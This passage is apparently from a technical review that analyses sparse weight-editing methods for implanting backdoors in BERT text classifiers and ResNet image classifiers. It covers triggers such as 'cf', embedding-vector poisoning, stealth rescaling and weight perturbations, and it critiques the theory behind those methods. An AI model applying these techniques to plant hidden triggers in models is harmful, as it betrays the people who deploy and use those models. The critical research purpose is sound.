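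For BERT, the method had to get from 110 million weights to a target of 1,000. Zhang and colleagues allowed no removals in the first 100 steps, held a round every 30 steps after that, and set η, the parameter that controls the size of each round, to 0.95. If each round keeps 95% of the weights still in the set, the reduction goes like this:

| Round | Training step | Weights that may still change |
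|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 104.5 million |
| 50 | 1,590 | 8.5 million |
| 100 | 3,090 | 651,000 |
| 150 | 4,590 | 50,100 |
| 200 | 6,090 | 3,860 |
| 226 | 6,870 | 1,016 |

One more round removes the last 16, so the reduction takes about 226 rounds, or about 6,800 of the run's 40,000 steps. Nearly all the remaining steps are available to train the final 1,000 weights.

The published algorithm, however, defines η as the fraction of weights that each round deletes. With η = 0.95, the first round would cut the set from 110 million weights to 5.5 million, and the fourth would reach 1,000 at about step 210. This definition contradicts the paper's advice to choose η so that Nη^R is about 1, where N is the number of parameters and R is the number of rounds that fit into a quarter to a half of the training. Nη^R is the number of weights left after R rounds only if η is the fraction kept. For BERT with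 η = 0.95, Nη^R falls to about 1 after 361 rounds, or 27% of the training, which is within the recommended range.

The settings for the image classifier don't follow the advice on either reading. If η = 0.9 is the fraction kept and there is a round every 10 steps, the set would shrink from 11 million weights to one in about 154 rounds, or 0.5% of the training. Anyone who reimplements the method has to choose between a gradual reduction and an abrupt one, and the paper has no experiment comparing them.

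### Backdoors in two text classifiers

Zhang and colleagues tested the methods on film reviews from two datasets, IMDB, which has full reviews, and SST-2, which has single sentences. For each dataset, they started with a fine-tuned BERT model. To teach it to label negative texts containing the trigger "cf" as positive, they inserted the trigger into training texts with a probability of one half. They ran every method for 40,000 training steps, with eight texts per step. Before editing, the models had a clean accuracy of 93.59% on IMDB and 92.03% on SST-2.

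| Method | Changed parameters | IMDB clean accuracy | IMDB attack success | IMDB consistency | SST-2 clean accuracy | SST-2 attack success | SST-2 consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning-based tuning | 110 million | 93.26% | 100.0% | 0.697 | 90.14% | 100.0% | 0.511 |
| Random selection | 10 million | 93.66% | 100.0% | 0.885 | 92.66% | 100.0% | 0.711 |
| Random selection | 1 million | 93.51% | 100.0% | 0.910 | 91.97% | 100.0% | 0.818 |
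| Random selection | 100,000 | 65.68% | 55.84% | 0.143 | 84.40% | 68.24% | 0.434 |
| Lagrange, λ = 0.4 | 22 million | 91.82% | 11.22% | 0.758 | 92.09% | 92.34% | 0.984 |
| Selection by loss change allocation | 1,000 | 93.23% | 100.0% | 0.835 | 90.94% | 99.10% | 0.824 |
| Dynamic, by change | 1,000 | 93.49% | 100.0% | 0.941 | 92.09% | 99.55% | 0.920 |

With 1,000 changed parameters, about nine in every million, the dynamic method raised consistency from 0.697 to 0.941 on IMDB and from 0.511 to 0.920 on SST-2. These scores imply that about 3.7% of IMDB reviews changed between right and wrong after poisoning-based tuning, compared with 0.7% after the dynamic edit. On SST-2, the shares were 8.0% and 1.2%, or about 70 and 10 of the 873 test sentences.

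Editing 1,000 well-chosen weights was enough to add the behaviour, but editing 100,000 random weights failed on both data sets and ruined the classifier's ordinary accuracy on IMDB. More than half of the 1,000 weights belonged to the vector BERT uses to represent the token "cf".

Edits that changed fewer parameters were not always more consistent. On IMDB, an edit to a million random weights had fewer side effects than an edit to the 1,000 weights with the best loss change allocation (consistency of 0.910 against 0.835). On SST-2, the Lagrange method had the highest consistency, 0.984, with 22 million changed weights. However, nearly 8% of the triggered sentences did not get the planted label, and a less effective backdoor might disturb the model less.

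The Lagrange method was also very sensitive to λ. On IMDB, the attack success rate was 99.17% at λ = 0.3, with 45 million changed weights, but 11.22% at λ = 0.4. On SST-2, the backdoor mostly worked at λ = 0.4 and still succeeded 75.45% of the time at λ = 0.6. Users would have to search for a suitable λ for each new task.

The design favours the initial models, because Zhang and colleagues evaluated each one on the test set after each of ten passes through the training data and kept the best version. Some of that version's correct answers were probably lucky, so almost any later change would appear to reduce accuracy slightly, and an edit that changes few answers would keep more of the lucky ones. This could exaggerate the gap in clean accuracy between tuning and surgery, though hardly enough to explain the difference between 70 changed answers and 10.

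### Comparing the methods on CIFAR-10

For a fuller comparison, Zhang and colleagues edited ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11 million parameters. The trigger was a pattern of five pixels near the bottom right corner, and the target label was "airplane". Each method trained for 200 passes through the 50,000 training images. Zhang and colleagues judged an edit by the lower of its clean accuracy and its attack success rate, because a backdoored model fails if either is low. From best to worst, the ranking was:

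1. dynamic, by change
2. dynamic, by gradient
3. selection by loss change allocation
4. selection by change
5. selection by gradient
6. Lagrange
7. random selection

The differences near the top were small:

| Method | Changed parameters | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | – | 93.87% | – | – |
| Poisoning-based tuning | 11 million | 92.72% | 98.56% | 0.572 |
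| Dynamic, by change | 500 | 94.01% | 98.25% | 0.819 |
| Dynamic, by gradient | 500 | 93.91% | 97.75% | 0.818 |
| Selection by loss change allocation | 1,000 | 93.75% | 98.07% | 0.807 |
| Selection by loss change allocation | 10,000 | 94.17% | 98.47% | 0.784 |
| Selection by change | 10,000 | 93.97% | 98.57% | 0.754 |
| Selection by gradient | 10,000 | 93.85% | 98.20% | 0.711 |
| Lagrange, λ = 0.2 | 488 | 92.28% | 94.60% | 0.715 |
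| Random selection | 10,000 | 91.01% | 95.96% | 0.641 |

The dynamic method kept the initial model's accuracy and almost matched the baseline's attack success rate when it changed 500 weights. This 500-weight edit is the surgery edit in the previous section's CIFAR-10 table.

Random selection did much better here than on the film reviews. With 10,000 weights changed, about 0.09% of ResNet-18 and the same share as 100,000 weights of BERT, the backdoor worked on 96% of triggered images and clean accuracy fell by less than three percentage points. The share of weights that an edit needs evidently depends on the network, the trigger and the task.

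Zhang and colleagues called an edit satisfactory if its clean accuracy did not differ significantly from the initial model's and its attack success rate did not differ significantly from the baseline's. They used t-tests on three runs. With so few runs, a real difference can easily go undetected, so passing is weak evidence that two methods perform equally well. The 500-weight edit passed, but a 100-weight edit failed because its attack success rate, 97.97%, differed significantly from the baseline's. Its consistency was slightly higher, at 0.829.

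The most striking result came from pushing n lower still:

| Weights changed by the dynamic method | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.65% | 97.97% | 0.829 |
| 10 | 92.76% | 96.87% | 0.736 |
| 3 | 91.47% | 95.51% | 0.683 |
| 2 | 86.38% | 86.02% | 0.489 |
| 1 | 92.88% | 10.50% | 0.761 |

Zhang and colleagues added a backdoor to an image classifier by changing only three of its 11 million weights. The backdoor had a success rate of 95.51%, and the classifier still labelled 91.47% of clean images correctly, a result they describe as "really surprising". They found that the changed weights always fed the same channel, one of 128 in an early layer, and that this channel usually responded strongly to the trigger.

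The three-weight edit was much less impressive at avoiding side effects. By the same conversion as before, about 4.5% of images switched between correct and incorrect classification, compared with 5.4% when all 11 million weights were tuned. The share that went from correct to incorrect was 3.4%, against 3.3% for full tuning. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) points out that limiting the number of changed weights restricts the structure of an edit but not the change in the network's outputs.

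With one weight changed, the backdoor disappeared. The attack success rate was 10.50%, about what an unedited classifier would score if the triggered test set includes the tenth of the images that actually show airplanes.

The comparison with poisoning-based tuning may not be entirely fair. ResNet-18 contains batch normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network using running averages from the training data. Zhang and colleagues report holding these averages fixed in the surgery runs but do not mention doing so for the baseline. If the averages changed during poisoning-based tuning, when half of the training images carried the trigger, they could have altered answers to clean images however many weights changed. Some of the gap between 0.572 and 0.819 would then come from the frozen averages, and a baseline run with frozen averages would show how much.

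### What the methods cost

The finished edit may change only 1,000 numbers, but finding them takes at least as much computation as ordinary tuning. Selection by change and selection by loss change allocation both require a complete run of poisoning-based tuning first, to produce a reference model. Loss change allocation also requires gradients at several points on the line between the original model and the reference model, five for BERT and seven for ResNet-18.

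The dynamic method does not need a reference model. But it starts by training all the weights, so it needs the memory for full tuning, plus two more numbers for each weight: its initial value, for the reset, and its indicator. The memory needed is small for a network with 110 million parameters, but it grows in proportion to the size of the network, even if the final edit is tiny.

Finding n takes further training runs, because Zhang and colleagues give no way to predict the right value. They ran one for each value they tried, 19 for the image classifier (from 1 to 10,000) and six for BERT (from 1,000 to 100 million). The smallest satisfactory edit changed about 500 weights on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on the film reviews, but 5 million out of 22 million in the dialogue systems they also edited. They suggest that this minimum reflects the complexity of the added behaviour, but the networks and data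 also differed, which could equally explain the variation.

Choosing a very small n doesn't avoid the search, because both the new behaviour and the old ones deteriorate when n is too small, as the edits to two weights of ResNet-18 and 100,000 random weights of BERT show. Zhang and colleagues explain that it is hard to fit the new pattern with so few weights while preserving what the model already knew. The experiments also seem to have had no separate validation data. If so, the reported n is the one that did best on the test set, which somewhat inflates its advantage over neighbouring values.

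### Later tests and uses

These results are from 2021 and cover networks with 11 to 110 million parameters. The original training data was available for the classifiers. Later that year, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues tested the Lagrange method with far less data, using 640 images for a larger ResNet and 64 texts for BERT.

| Data set | Consistency, poisoning-based tuning | Consistency, Lagrange method |
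|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.697 | 0.752 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.775 | 0.806 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.705 | 0.699 |
| IMDB | 0.350 | 0.465 |
| SST-2 | 0.676 | 0.704 |

The method improved consistency on four of the five data sets, but by much less than the dynamic method had in the original experiments. On IMDB, clean accuracy dropped from 93.59% to 83.64%. This was better than the 78.91% after poisoning-based tuning, but the drop was still too large for a precise edit. Another method from the same paper, which penalises changes in the network's outputs on clean inputs, had higher consistency on all five data sets.

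This test was only partial, because Zhang, Lyu and colleagues left out the dynamic and selecting methods. They also don't report how many weights the Lagrange method changed in their runs, so it's unclear from the results whether sparsity produced the improvement. The two papers also have the same lead author. The later paper says the earlier work changed a 10⁻⁴ share of parameters in text classification, but the earlier paper reports 9.1 × 10⁻⁶.

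Language models have since become much larger and more general, so a backdoor has to leave many more abilities intact. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, criticises earlier backdoors based on weight manipulation on these grounds. It says they were designed mainly for encoder models such as BERT and for classification, need a lot of poisoned data, and are prone to side effects on unrelated tasks. The survey is criticising a group of methods, but much of its description fits the experiments on film reviews. Those experiments measured side effects only on the task the model had been fine-tuned for, so they can't show whether an edited general-purpose model would still translate or summarise as before.

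Researchers still use the number of changed parameters as a measure, even when they find the weights in other ways. Wang and colleagues had a language model, GPT-6 Astra, edit the weights of a news classifier with 494 million parameters, without training data or gradients. One of its edits changed 119,300 weights, or 0.02%, and every triggered article in the test got the planted label. Clean accuracy fell from 94.79% to 94.50%, compared with 94.02% after poisoning-based tuning, which changed 99.84% of the weights. Although sparse, the edit changed over a hundred times as many weights as the dynamic method had changed in BERT.

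When automated editors choose their own method, they also usually change many weights. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026), language models planted backdoors in other language models without instructions on which algorithm to use. In 17 of 18 runs, the editor rewrote an entire weight matrix. In the remaining run, it changed 6,144 parameters, all in a single neuron, in a model with about a billion. One of the matrix edits, in a model three times that size, altered 22.47 million weights, but the changes were small, with a relative norm of only 0.54%. That edit made the backdoor work on every triggered review in the final test.

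## Does changing fewer parameters cause fewer side effects?

The 2021 surgery methods rest on a general claim, that an edit which changes fewer parameters should have fewer side effects. Zhang and colleagues argue for it from three premises:

1. A few units in a network control its response to a given pattern, so an edit can change that response through a few weights.
2. Changing only m weights limits the complexity of the functions that the edit can produce.
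3. An edit that can produce only simple functions changes the responses to few inputs.

Changing far fewer weights does not always cause far fewer side effects. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, editing three weights in ResNet-18 changed nearly as many answers as tuning all 11 million did. The owner of an edited model therefore can't judge its side effects just by counting the changed weights, without testing it on clean inputs.

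### Grandmother cells

The first premise comes from neuroscience. A "grandmother cell" is a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one complex and meaningful stimulus, such as a picture of one's grandmother. Zhang and colleagues trace the idea to a 1967 book by Jerzy Konorski and write that later research confirmed that such cells exist. But the title of one of the two papers they cite for this describes it as a comment on an "attempt to revive" the hypothesis, which suggests that the finding was not established. The argument depends only on such units existing in artificial networks, however, and Zhang and colleagues looked for them in their own edited models.

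In BERT, more than half of the 1,000 changed weights were in the vector for the trigger word "cf" (its embedding). BERT's design gives every word or word piece in its vocabulary its own vector, which is used only when that word or piece occurs. This makes the vector a convenient place for an edit, but training didn't create it as a detector for "cf". A trigger made of pixels has no weights set aside for it in this way.

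The backdoor didn't depend much on this vector, either. When Zhang and colleagues let only a random million of BERT's 110 million weights change, the backdoor still worked on every triggered text, even though a random million includes only about seven of the vector's 768 numbers. Apparently, many different sets of weights can produce the response to "cf", and most of them have no special connection with the word.

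Zhang and colleagues compared ResNet-18's activity on a blank image with and without the trigger in the corner. Most of the 128 channels in the layer they examined showed no difference. The channel fed by the three changed weights usually showed one, and it usually ranked among the ten channels with the largest difference.

This shows that the channel was sensitive to the trigger. A grandmother cell would also have to ignore everything else, which a blank image can't test because it contains nothing else. The side effects of the three-weight edit suggest that the channel also helps to classify ordinary photographs. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they measured the activity before or after the edit. If they measured it afterwards, the edit may have produced some of the response.

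### Changing the vector of a single word

The trigger "cf" comes from Kurita, Michel and Neubig's *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020). Before training on poisoned data, they replaced the trigger's vector with the average vector of ten words strongly associated with the target label, which for film reviews would be words like "great" and "amazing". They called this replacement "embedding surgery". They then trained the rest of the network as well.

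Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, change only the trigger's embedding vector. They insert the trigger at random positions in texts, compute the gradient of the loss for the target label, and use it to update the vector. After each step they rescale the vector to its original length, to make the edit harder to notice. The texts needn't relate to the model's task, so an attacker without suitable data can use passages from Wikipedia.

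They compared this with poisoning-based tuning of all parameters on five data sets, two of which (QNLI and QQP) use sentence pairs. The table gives clean accuracy.

| Data set | Before | All parameters, task texts | All parameters, Wikipedia texts | One vector, either kind of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.55% | 91.51% | 62.39% | 92.55% |
| IMDB | 93.58% | 88.56% | 50.08% | 93.57% |
| Amazon reviews | 97.03% | 96.42% | 89.25% | 97.00% |
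| QNLI | 91.56% | 90.08% | 52.70% | 91.56% |
| QQP | 91.41% | 89.96% | 43.23% | 91.38% |

The one-vector backdoor succeeded on at least 98.6% of triggered texts in all these runs. It was less reliable when trained on texts much shorter than those it was tested on. A vector trained on SST-2's short sentences worked on only 73% of the Amazon reviews.

Yang and colleagues point out that the edited model's predictions stay exactly the same on any text without the trigger word. Such a text never uses the changed vector, so the calculation is the same as before. This result follows from the network's design rather than from a test, and it is much stronger than a high consistency score.

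They also assume that the trigger doesn't occur in the clean test data, in which case accuracy could not change. But accuracy fell slightly on three of the five data sets. The drop of 0.03 percentage points on Amazon corresponds to about 120 of 400,000 reviews, and the drop on QQP to about 12 of 40,000 pairs. Since the edit changed nothing else, the texts that the model newly got wrong must already have contained the trigger.

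People can trigger a backdoor by accident. Yang and colleagues drew their triggers from five that Kurita and colleagues had used: "cf", "mn", "bb", "tq" and "mb". All five occur in a large collection of books, though fewer than 5,000 times, and a customer reviewing a memory card might well write "mb" for megabytes. With "mb" as the trigger, the model would classify the customer's complaint as praise. By the usual definition, such a review isn't a clean input, because it contains the trigger.

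How often this happens depends on the word. Editing the vector for "the", which Kurita and colleagues give as an example of a trigger too common to use, would change as many numbers as editing the one for "cf", but the edited vector would enter the calculation for nearly every English text. The difference in side effects comes entirely from how many inputs use the edited vector.

Even changing the vectors of common words can have few side effects if the training data include examples that discourage them. In *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) used a trigger that required three ordinary words, such as "friends", "cinema" and "weekend", to all be present. They changed only those three words' vectors, using two kinds of altered text. They gave texts with all three words the target label and kept the correct label for texts with only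 two.

On IMDB, the backdoor succeeded on 95.66% of triggered reviews, and clean accuracy was 93.49%, compared with 93.46% before the edit. When the researchers inserted phrases containing only part of the trigger, 8.35% of the reviews got the target label, close to the 6% or 7% that an unedited model mislabelled after similar insertions. Without the second kind of text, the edit would have changed the same 2,304 numbers, but a review that merely mentioned friends could have set off the backdoor.

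### The complexity of what an edit can produce

Zhang and colleagues make the second premise precise using the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a measure of how varied a set of classifiers is. A set of classifiers shatters n inputs if, for each of the 2ⁿ ways to label them with zeros and ones, some classifier in the set produces that labelling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest group of inputs that the set shatters.

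For example, the set of all rules that label a number positive if it exceeds some threshold can shatter any single number but no pair of numbers, because no threshold makes the smaller one positive and the larger one negative. The VC dimension of this set is therefore 1.

The theorem concerns a perceptron, a single unit that outputs 1 if w·x > 0 and 0 otherwise, where w·x is the sum of the inputs multiplied by their weights. It has d weights, and an edit may change at most m of them, with m smaller than about 0.37d − 1. If H is the set of all perceptrons that such an edit can produce, then

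m ≤ VC(H) ≤ 2(m + 1) log₂(ed/(m + 1))

where e is 2.718.

The lower limit follows from an example with m editable weights and m inputs. Each input has a 1 in the position of a different editable weight and zeros elsewhere, so its score equals that weight. The edit can make each weight positive or negative independently of the others, so it can give the m inputs any labelling.

To find the upper limit, suppose first that we have already chosen which m weights to change. An input's new score is its old score plus the sum of the m changes, each multiplied by the corresponding input value. The edited unit therefore works like a perceptron whose m + 1 inputs are these m values and the old score. A perceptron with m + 1 weights has a VC dimension of m + 1, so by the Sauer–Shelah lemma, such perceptrons can label n inputs in at most (en/(m + 1))^(m+1) ways.

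The editor can also choose which m weights to change, so the total number of labellings is at most the maximum for any one choice times the number of possible choices. Shattering n inputs takes 2ⁿ labellings. As n grows, 2ⁿ eventually exceeds the total, and the VC dimension can't be larger than the first n for which this happens.

The published proof mistakenly uses (d/m)ᵐ here as an upper limit on the number of ways to choose m weights from d. This is too small. For example, there are 45 ways to choose two weights from ten, but (10/2)² is 25. The theorem still holds because, whenever the corrected count doesn't yield the stated limit, that limit is at least d, and no perceptron with d weights has a VC dimension above d.

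These cases also show how little the theorem covers. For a perceptron with 1,000 weights, it gives:

| Weights changed (m) | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 42 |
| 10 | 10 | 175 |
| 50 | 50 | 585 |
| 100 | 100 | 960 |
| 107 | 107 | 1,005 |

Editing 10 weights definitely allows less freedom than retraining all 1,000. When 107 or more weights change, the theorem's upper limit on the VC dimension exceeds 1,000, the value for an unrestricted perceptron, so the theorem no longer shows that the edit has less freedom than full retraining.

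BERT and ResNet-18 aren't perceptrons, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Even if it did, putting BERT's 110 million weights and the 1,000 changed ones into the formula would give an upper limit of about 36,400. That is far more than the 873 test sentences of SST-2, so the limit wouldn't rule out any labelling of them.

The proof doesn't carry over to deep networks either, because it needs a score that is a weighted sum of the inputs. In a deep network, a change in an early layer passes through many non-linear steps before it reaches the output. For functions in general, the number of parameters doesn't limit the VC dimension. For example, the rule "positive if sin(ax) > 0" has a single parameter, a, and an infinite VC dimension. Ordinary networks are less extreme than this, but a result about them would need a different proof.

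### From low complexity to few changed answers

The third premise has the largest gap. A low VC dimension limits how many different combinations of answers an edit could produce, but not how many answers the edit changes.

Changing a single parameter can ruin the review classifier from the first section. If somebody raises its bias from 0.1 to 20 and leaves all the weights alone, the logit of the hostile review goes from −9.6 to 10.3, and practically every other review is classified as positive too. On a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, accuracy would fall to about 50%. Such edits also have almost no complexity. They only move the threshold on the old score, so the classifiers they can produce have a VC dimension of just 1.

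Conversely, an edit can change every parameter without changing any decision. Doubling all seven parameters of the same classifier doubles every logit. The probability for the mixed review in the table rises from 0.70 to 0.84, but every review keeps its label because doubling a number doesn't change its sign.

VC dimension limits how far a classifier's results on a random sample can differ from its results on new inputs of the same kind. This applies to the share of changed answers as well as to accuracy. If an edit changes few answers on a clean random sample considerably larger than the VC dimension, there is good reason to expect few changes on other clean inputs of the same kind. Changing fewer parameters can make this test more trustworthy, but the test is still necessary.

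### The experimental evidence

Even if the argument fails as a proof, it may still describe what usually happens. The best evidence that it does comes from the experiments in which Zhang and colleagues chose BERT's editable weights at random, because those weights had no special relation to the trigger. The shares in the table are calculated from the published accuracies and consistency scores, using the same conversion as before.

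| Weights allowed to change | IMDB consistency | IMDB answers changed | SST-2 consistency | SST-2 answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 million (all) | 0.697 | 3.7% | 0.511 | 8.0% |
| 100 million | 0.723 | 3.4% | 0.565 | 6.4% |
| 10 million | 0.885 | 1.4% | 0.711 | 4.1% |
| 1 million | 0.910 | 1.1% | 0.818 | 2.7% |
| 100,000 | 0.143 | 33% | 0.434 | 13% |

Each reduction in the number of changed weights, from 110 million down to 1 million, improved consistency on both data sets. The attack success rate stayed at 100%, so a weaker backdoor can't explain the improvement. Zhang and colleagues take this to confirm their theory.

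The last row doesn't fit the theory. When training could change only 100,000 random weights, a third of the IMDB answers changed between right and wrong, about nine times as many as after full tuning. The VC dimension can't have risen when the number of editable weights fell. The editable weights were probably so badly placed that training could add the backdoor only by disrupting the network's other behaviour.

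The improvement in the upper rows may also come from a smaller overall change to the weights. AdamW takes nearly uniform steps, so each editable weight plausibly moved about as far in every run. If so, the total distance moved when editing a million weights was only about a tenth of that when editing 110 million (the square root of 1/110, with distance measured as the root of the summed squares). Either the smaller number of changed weights or the shorter distance could have preserved the old answers. Zhang and colleagues don't report the distances, so we can't tell from this experiment which one did.

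Another of their results suggests that the total size of the changes matters more than the number of weights changed. The Lagrange method, which penalises total size, had the highest consistency on SST-2 (0.984) although it altered 22 million weights. About two of the 873 test sentences changed between right and wrong, compared with about ten after the dynamic method altered 1,000 weights. The difference is small, and the Lagrange method's weaker backdoor may account for part of it, but changing 22,000 times as many weights caused no more side effects in this test.

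A stronger penalty reduced the number of changed weights to 7.7 million and weakened the backdoor further. Consistency was slightly lower, at 0.961, which suggests that neither changing fewer weights nor weakening the backdoor is enough to reduce side effects, though the difference again amounts to only a few sentences. On IMDB, however, the Lagrange method's edit to 45 million weights had a consistency of 0.882, below the dynamic method's 0.941.

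Edits that change the same number of weights can differ considerably in their side effects. On CIFAR-10, the four ways of selecting 10,000 weights gave consistency scores from 0.641 to 0.784. In more recent experiments by Wang and colleagues, the successful ResNet-18 edit that changed the fewest weights reduced clean accuracy the most.

Changing fewer weights reduces side effects when it keeps the edit away from weights that ordinary inputs depend on, or when it keeps the total change small. It doesn't help if the editor chooses the weights badly or changes a few of them by a large amount.

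### What a sparse edit is still good for

A sparse edit has practical advantages that don't depend on its side effects. For example, it takes less data to send to users who already have the original model. Zhang and colleagues compressed the list of differences between the old and new weights of ResNet-18. The compressed file was about 39 MB after poisoning-based tuning and 26 KB after an edit to 100 weights. Most of the 26 KB encodes zeros. A list of just the 100 positions and new values would need less than 1 KB.

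Storing the 100 old values takes equally little space, and restoring them removes the edit completely. If a company wants a greeting for two weeks in winter, this is more convenient than storing a second copy of the network.

A sparse edit can also be easier to check. If every changed weight is multiplied by zero when the network processes an input, the edit cannot change the answer for that input. When the edit changes only the vector of a rare word, the owner can check this by searching the text for the word. When it changes three weights that feed one channel of an image classifier, the owner has to run the network and look at the values entering those weights, which will seldom all be zero on ordinary photographs. If the edit changes millions of weights across every layer, hardly any input will pass this check, even if none of the answers changed.

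## Keeping the weights close and the outputs fixed

To reduce side effects, an editor can limit how many weights change, how far they move, or how much the network's outputs change on clean inputs. The 2021 surgery methods limit the number of changed weights. Distance usually means either the L2 norm of the edit (the square root of the summed squared changes) or the L∞ norm (the largest change to any single weight). Users notice only the outputs, and in a linear model, distance can predict output changes as poorly as the number of changed weights does.

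### Three edits to a linear model

Take a classifier that scores a picture by multiplying the brightness of each pixel, from 0 to 1, by a weight and adding up the products. An edit δ to the weights changes the score of picture x by δ·x. The average squared change over clean pictures is

δᵀ E[xxᵀ] δ

where E[xxᵀ] is a matrix that holds, for every pair of pixels, the average product of their brightnesses. Suppose that a pixel in the middle has an average squared brightness of 0.25 and that the pixels in one corner are always dark in clean pictures. The trigger lights up the corner pixels whose weights the edit changes.

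| Edit | Weights changed | L2 norm | L∞ norm | Typical change in clean scores | Change caused by the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 0.4 to one middle weight | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | – |
| Add 10 to one corner weight | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Add 0.1 to each of 100 corner weights | 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 10 |

The edit to the middle weight is sparse and fairly small, but it is the only one that changes the score of any clean picture. Of the two corner edits, one is 10 times as long and the other changes 100 times as many weights, yet neither changes those scores.

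A harmless direction can also combine several weights. If two neighbouring pixels always have the same brightness in clean pictures, adding 5 to one weight and subtracting 5 from the other changes no clean score. Any picture in which the two pixels differ could then serve as the trigger.

### A limit on how far each weight may move

An attacker may want a small edit to avoid detection rather than to limit side effects. Garg, Goel and Kumar (2020), in *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, imagine somebody who breaks into a public download site and slightly alters the weights of a model stored there. They call such an edit an adversarial weight perturbation, by analogy with the tiny changes to an image that make a classifier mislabel it. Users could mistake the edit for rounding error, which also changes weights slightly when a model is moved between devices.

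Their method starts from the trained model M and adds a triggered copy of every training example. The edited model M′ has a different loss for each kind of input:

- for a triggered input, the cross-entropy between the prediction of M′ and the target label
- for a clean input, λ times the cross-entropy between the prediction of M′ and the prediction of M

Clean examples train the model to reproduce the original model's answers, including the wrong ones, instead of the correct labels. After every training step, any weight that has moved more than ε from its initial value goes back to the edge of the permitted range. With ε = 0.01, a weight that started at 0.500 and moved to 0.513 goes back to 0.510. This procedure is called projected gradient descent.

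On CIFAR-10, the trigger was a black 5 × 5 pixel square and the target label was "dog". The table shows results for the smallest and largest of three classifiers and gives the size of the edit as a percentage of the L2 norm of the original weights.

| Limit ε | ResNet-20 clean accuracy | Attack success | Size of edit | ResNet-56 clean accuracy | Attack success | Size of edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
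| Before the edit | 91.48% | – | – | 93.27% | – | – |
| 0.002 | 86.82% | 18.11% | 1.8% | 89.34% | 75.39% | 2.9% |
| 0.005 | 87.27% | 90.62% | 4.2% | 91.95% | 99.92% | 5.7% |
| 0.01 | 89.76% | 99.78% | 6.9% | 92.23% | 99.99% | 9.5% |
| 0.02 | 90.03% | 99.95% | 8.7% | 92.52% | 99.98% | 11.8% |
| No limit | 90.21% | 99.98% | 9.1% | 92.89% | 99.99% | 13.0% |

A very small change is evidently enough to add a backdoor. But clean accuracy fell in all three classifiers each time the limit was tightened, so keeping the change small did not protect the old behaviour. A small convolutional network for film reviews behaved similarly. Its clean accuracy was 79.96% before the edit, 79.76% after an edit with no limit, 75.77% at ε = 0.01 and 72.76% at ε = 0.005. At ε = 0.001 it was back to 79.60%, but the backdoor worked only 52% of the time, about as often as chance.

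Garg and colleagues suggest that under a tight limit training finds weights that produce the backdoor but not the right outputs on clean pictures, and that only a looser limit leaves room for both. The linear model shows how this could happen. If the trigger is a single corner pixel and no weight may move by more than 0.1, the corner weight can add only 0.1 to the score. The rest of the increase has to come from weights that also affect the scores of clean pictures.

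Raising λ moved clean accuracy back towards its original value but made the backdoor less reliable. Garg and colleagues report only accuracy, not how many answers changed. On one data set, a classifier that separates subjective from objective sentences went from 88.01% to 89.96% accuracy after an edit with no limit, so at least 1.95% of its answers changed, even though the loss rewarded it for copying the original model. Garg and colleagues think the extra copies of examples that already had the target label may have contributed to the gain.

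### Why tuning ends close to where it started

Even without a limit, the edit to ResNet-20 was only 9% as long as the original weight vector. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues found a similarly small change in ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10. When they tuned a clean model on the full poisoned data, it ended at an L2 distance of 2.1 from its starting point, whereas a backdoored model trained from random weights was 44.1 away from the clean one. They argue that a backdoored solution usually exists near the clean weights and that training tends to stop there.

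To show that a nearby solution exists, they compare the conditions for a minimum before and after tuning. Let L be the average loss on clean examples, L* the average loss on poisoned examples, and η the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. The original weights θ are at a minimum of L, so the gradient ∇L(θ) is zero. Tuning on both kinds of example leads to weights θ + δ at which

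∇L(θ + δ) + η∇L*(θ + δ) = 0

If δ is small, the first term is approximately Hδ. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the clean loss, which measures how sharply that loss curves in each direction. The gradient in the second term is approximately g*, the gradient of the poisoned loss at the original weights. So Hδ + ηg* ≈ 0, and

δ ≈ −ηH⁻¹g*

Tuning moves the weights against g*, the gradient of the loss on poisoned examples, which lowers that loss. Multiplying by H⁻¹, the inverse Hessian of the clean loss, makes the movement larger in directions where the clean loss is flat. A weight change δ raises the clean loss by about ½δᵀHδ.

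Suppose the backdoor works once the poisoned loss has fallen by 2, and g* has length 4 and lies along a single direction of curvature μ. The weights must then move 2/4 = 0.5, and the clean loss rises by ½ × μ × 0.25. With μ = 8, the rise is 1.0 and η has to be 1, which means one poisoned example for every clean one. With μ = 0.08, the rise is 0.01 and one poisoned example for every hundred clean ones is enough.

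The distance is 0.5 in both cases. In this calculation, a flat direction reduces the damage to clean data and the amount of poison needed, but the distance depends on the length of g*. Flatness affects the distance only when g* mixes several directions. H⁻¹ then turns the edit towards the flat ones, which makes it longer unless g* already points mostly that way. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that triggers in flat directions keep the edit small.

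The film-review classifier in the first section used logistic regression. For this kind of classifier, H is a weighted average of xxᵀ over the clean data, much like the matrix in the linear example. The flat directions are therefore those along which clean inputs have very small components. This is why Zhang, Lyu and colleagues recommend putting the trigger on low-variance features, such as a blank corner of a picture or a rare word.

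Low variance alone isn't enough, because the presence of a very common word such as "the" also varies little. An edit that raised the weight on "the" would have to lower the bias by the same amount to compensate, and the trigger would then be a review without "the".

The formula also fails in the most favourable case, when a corner pixel is always dark. The curvature for that pixel's weight is then exactly zero, so H has no inverse. The clean loss does not limit the weight, which can keep growing as long as that reduces the loss on triggered pictures.

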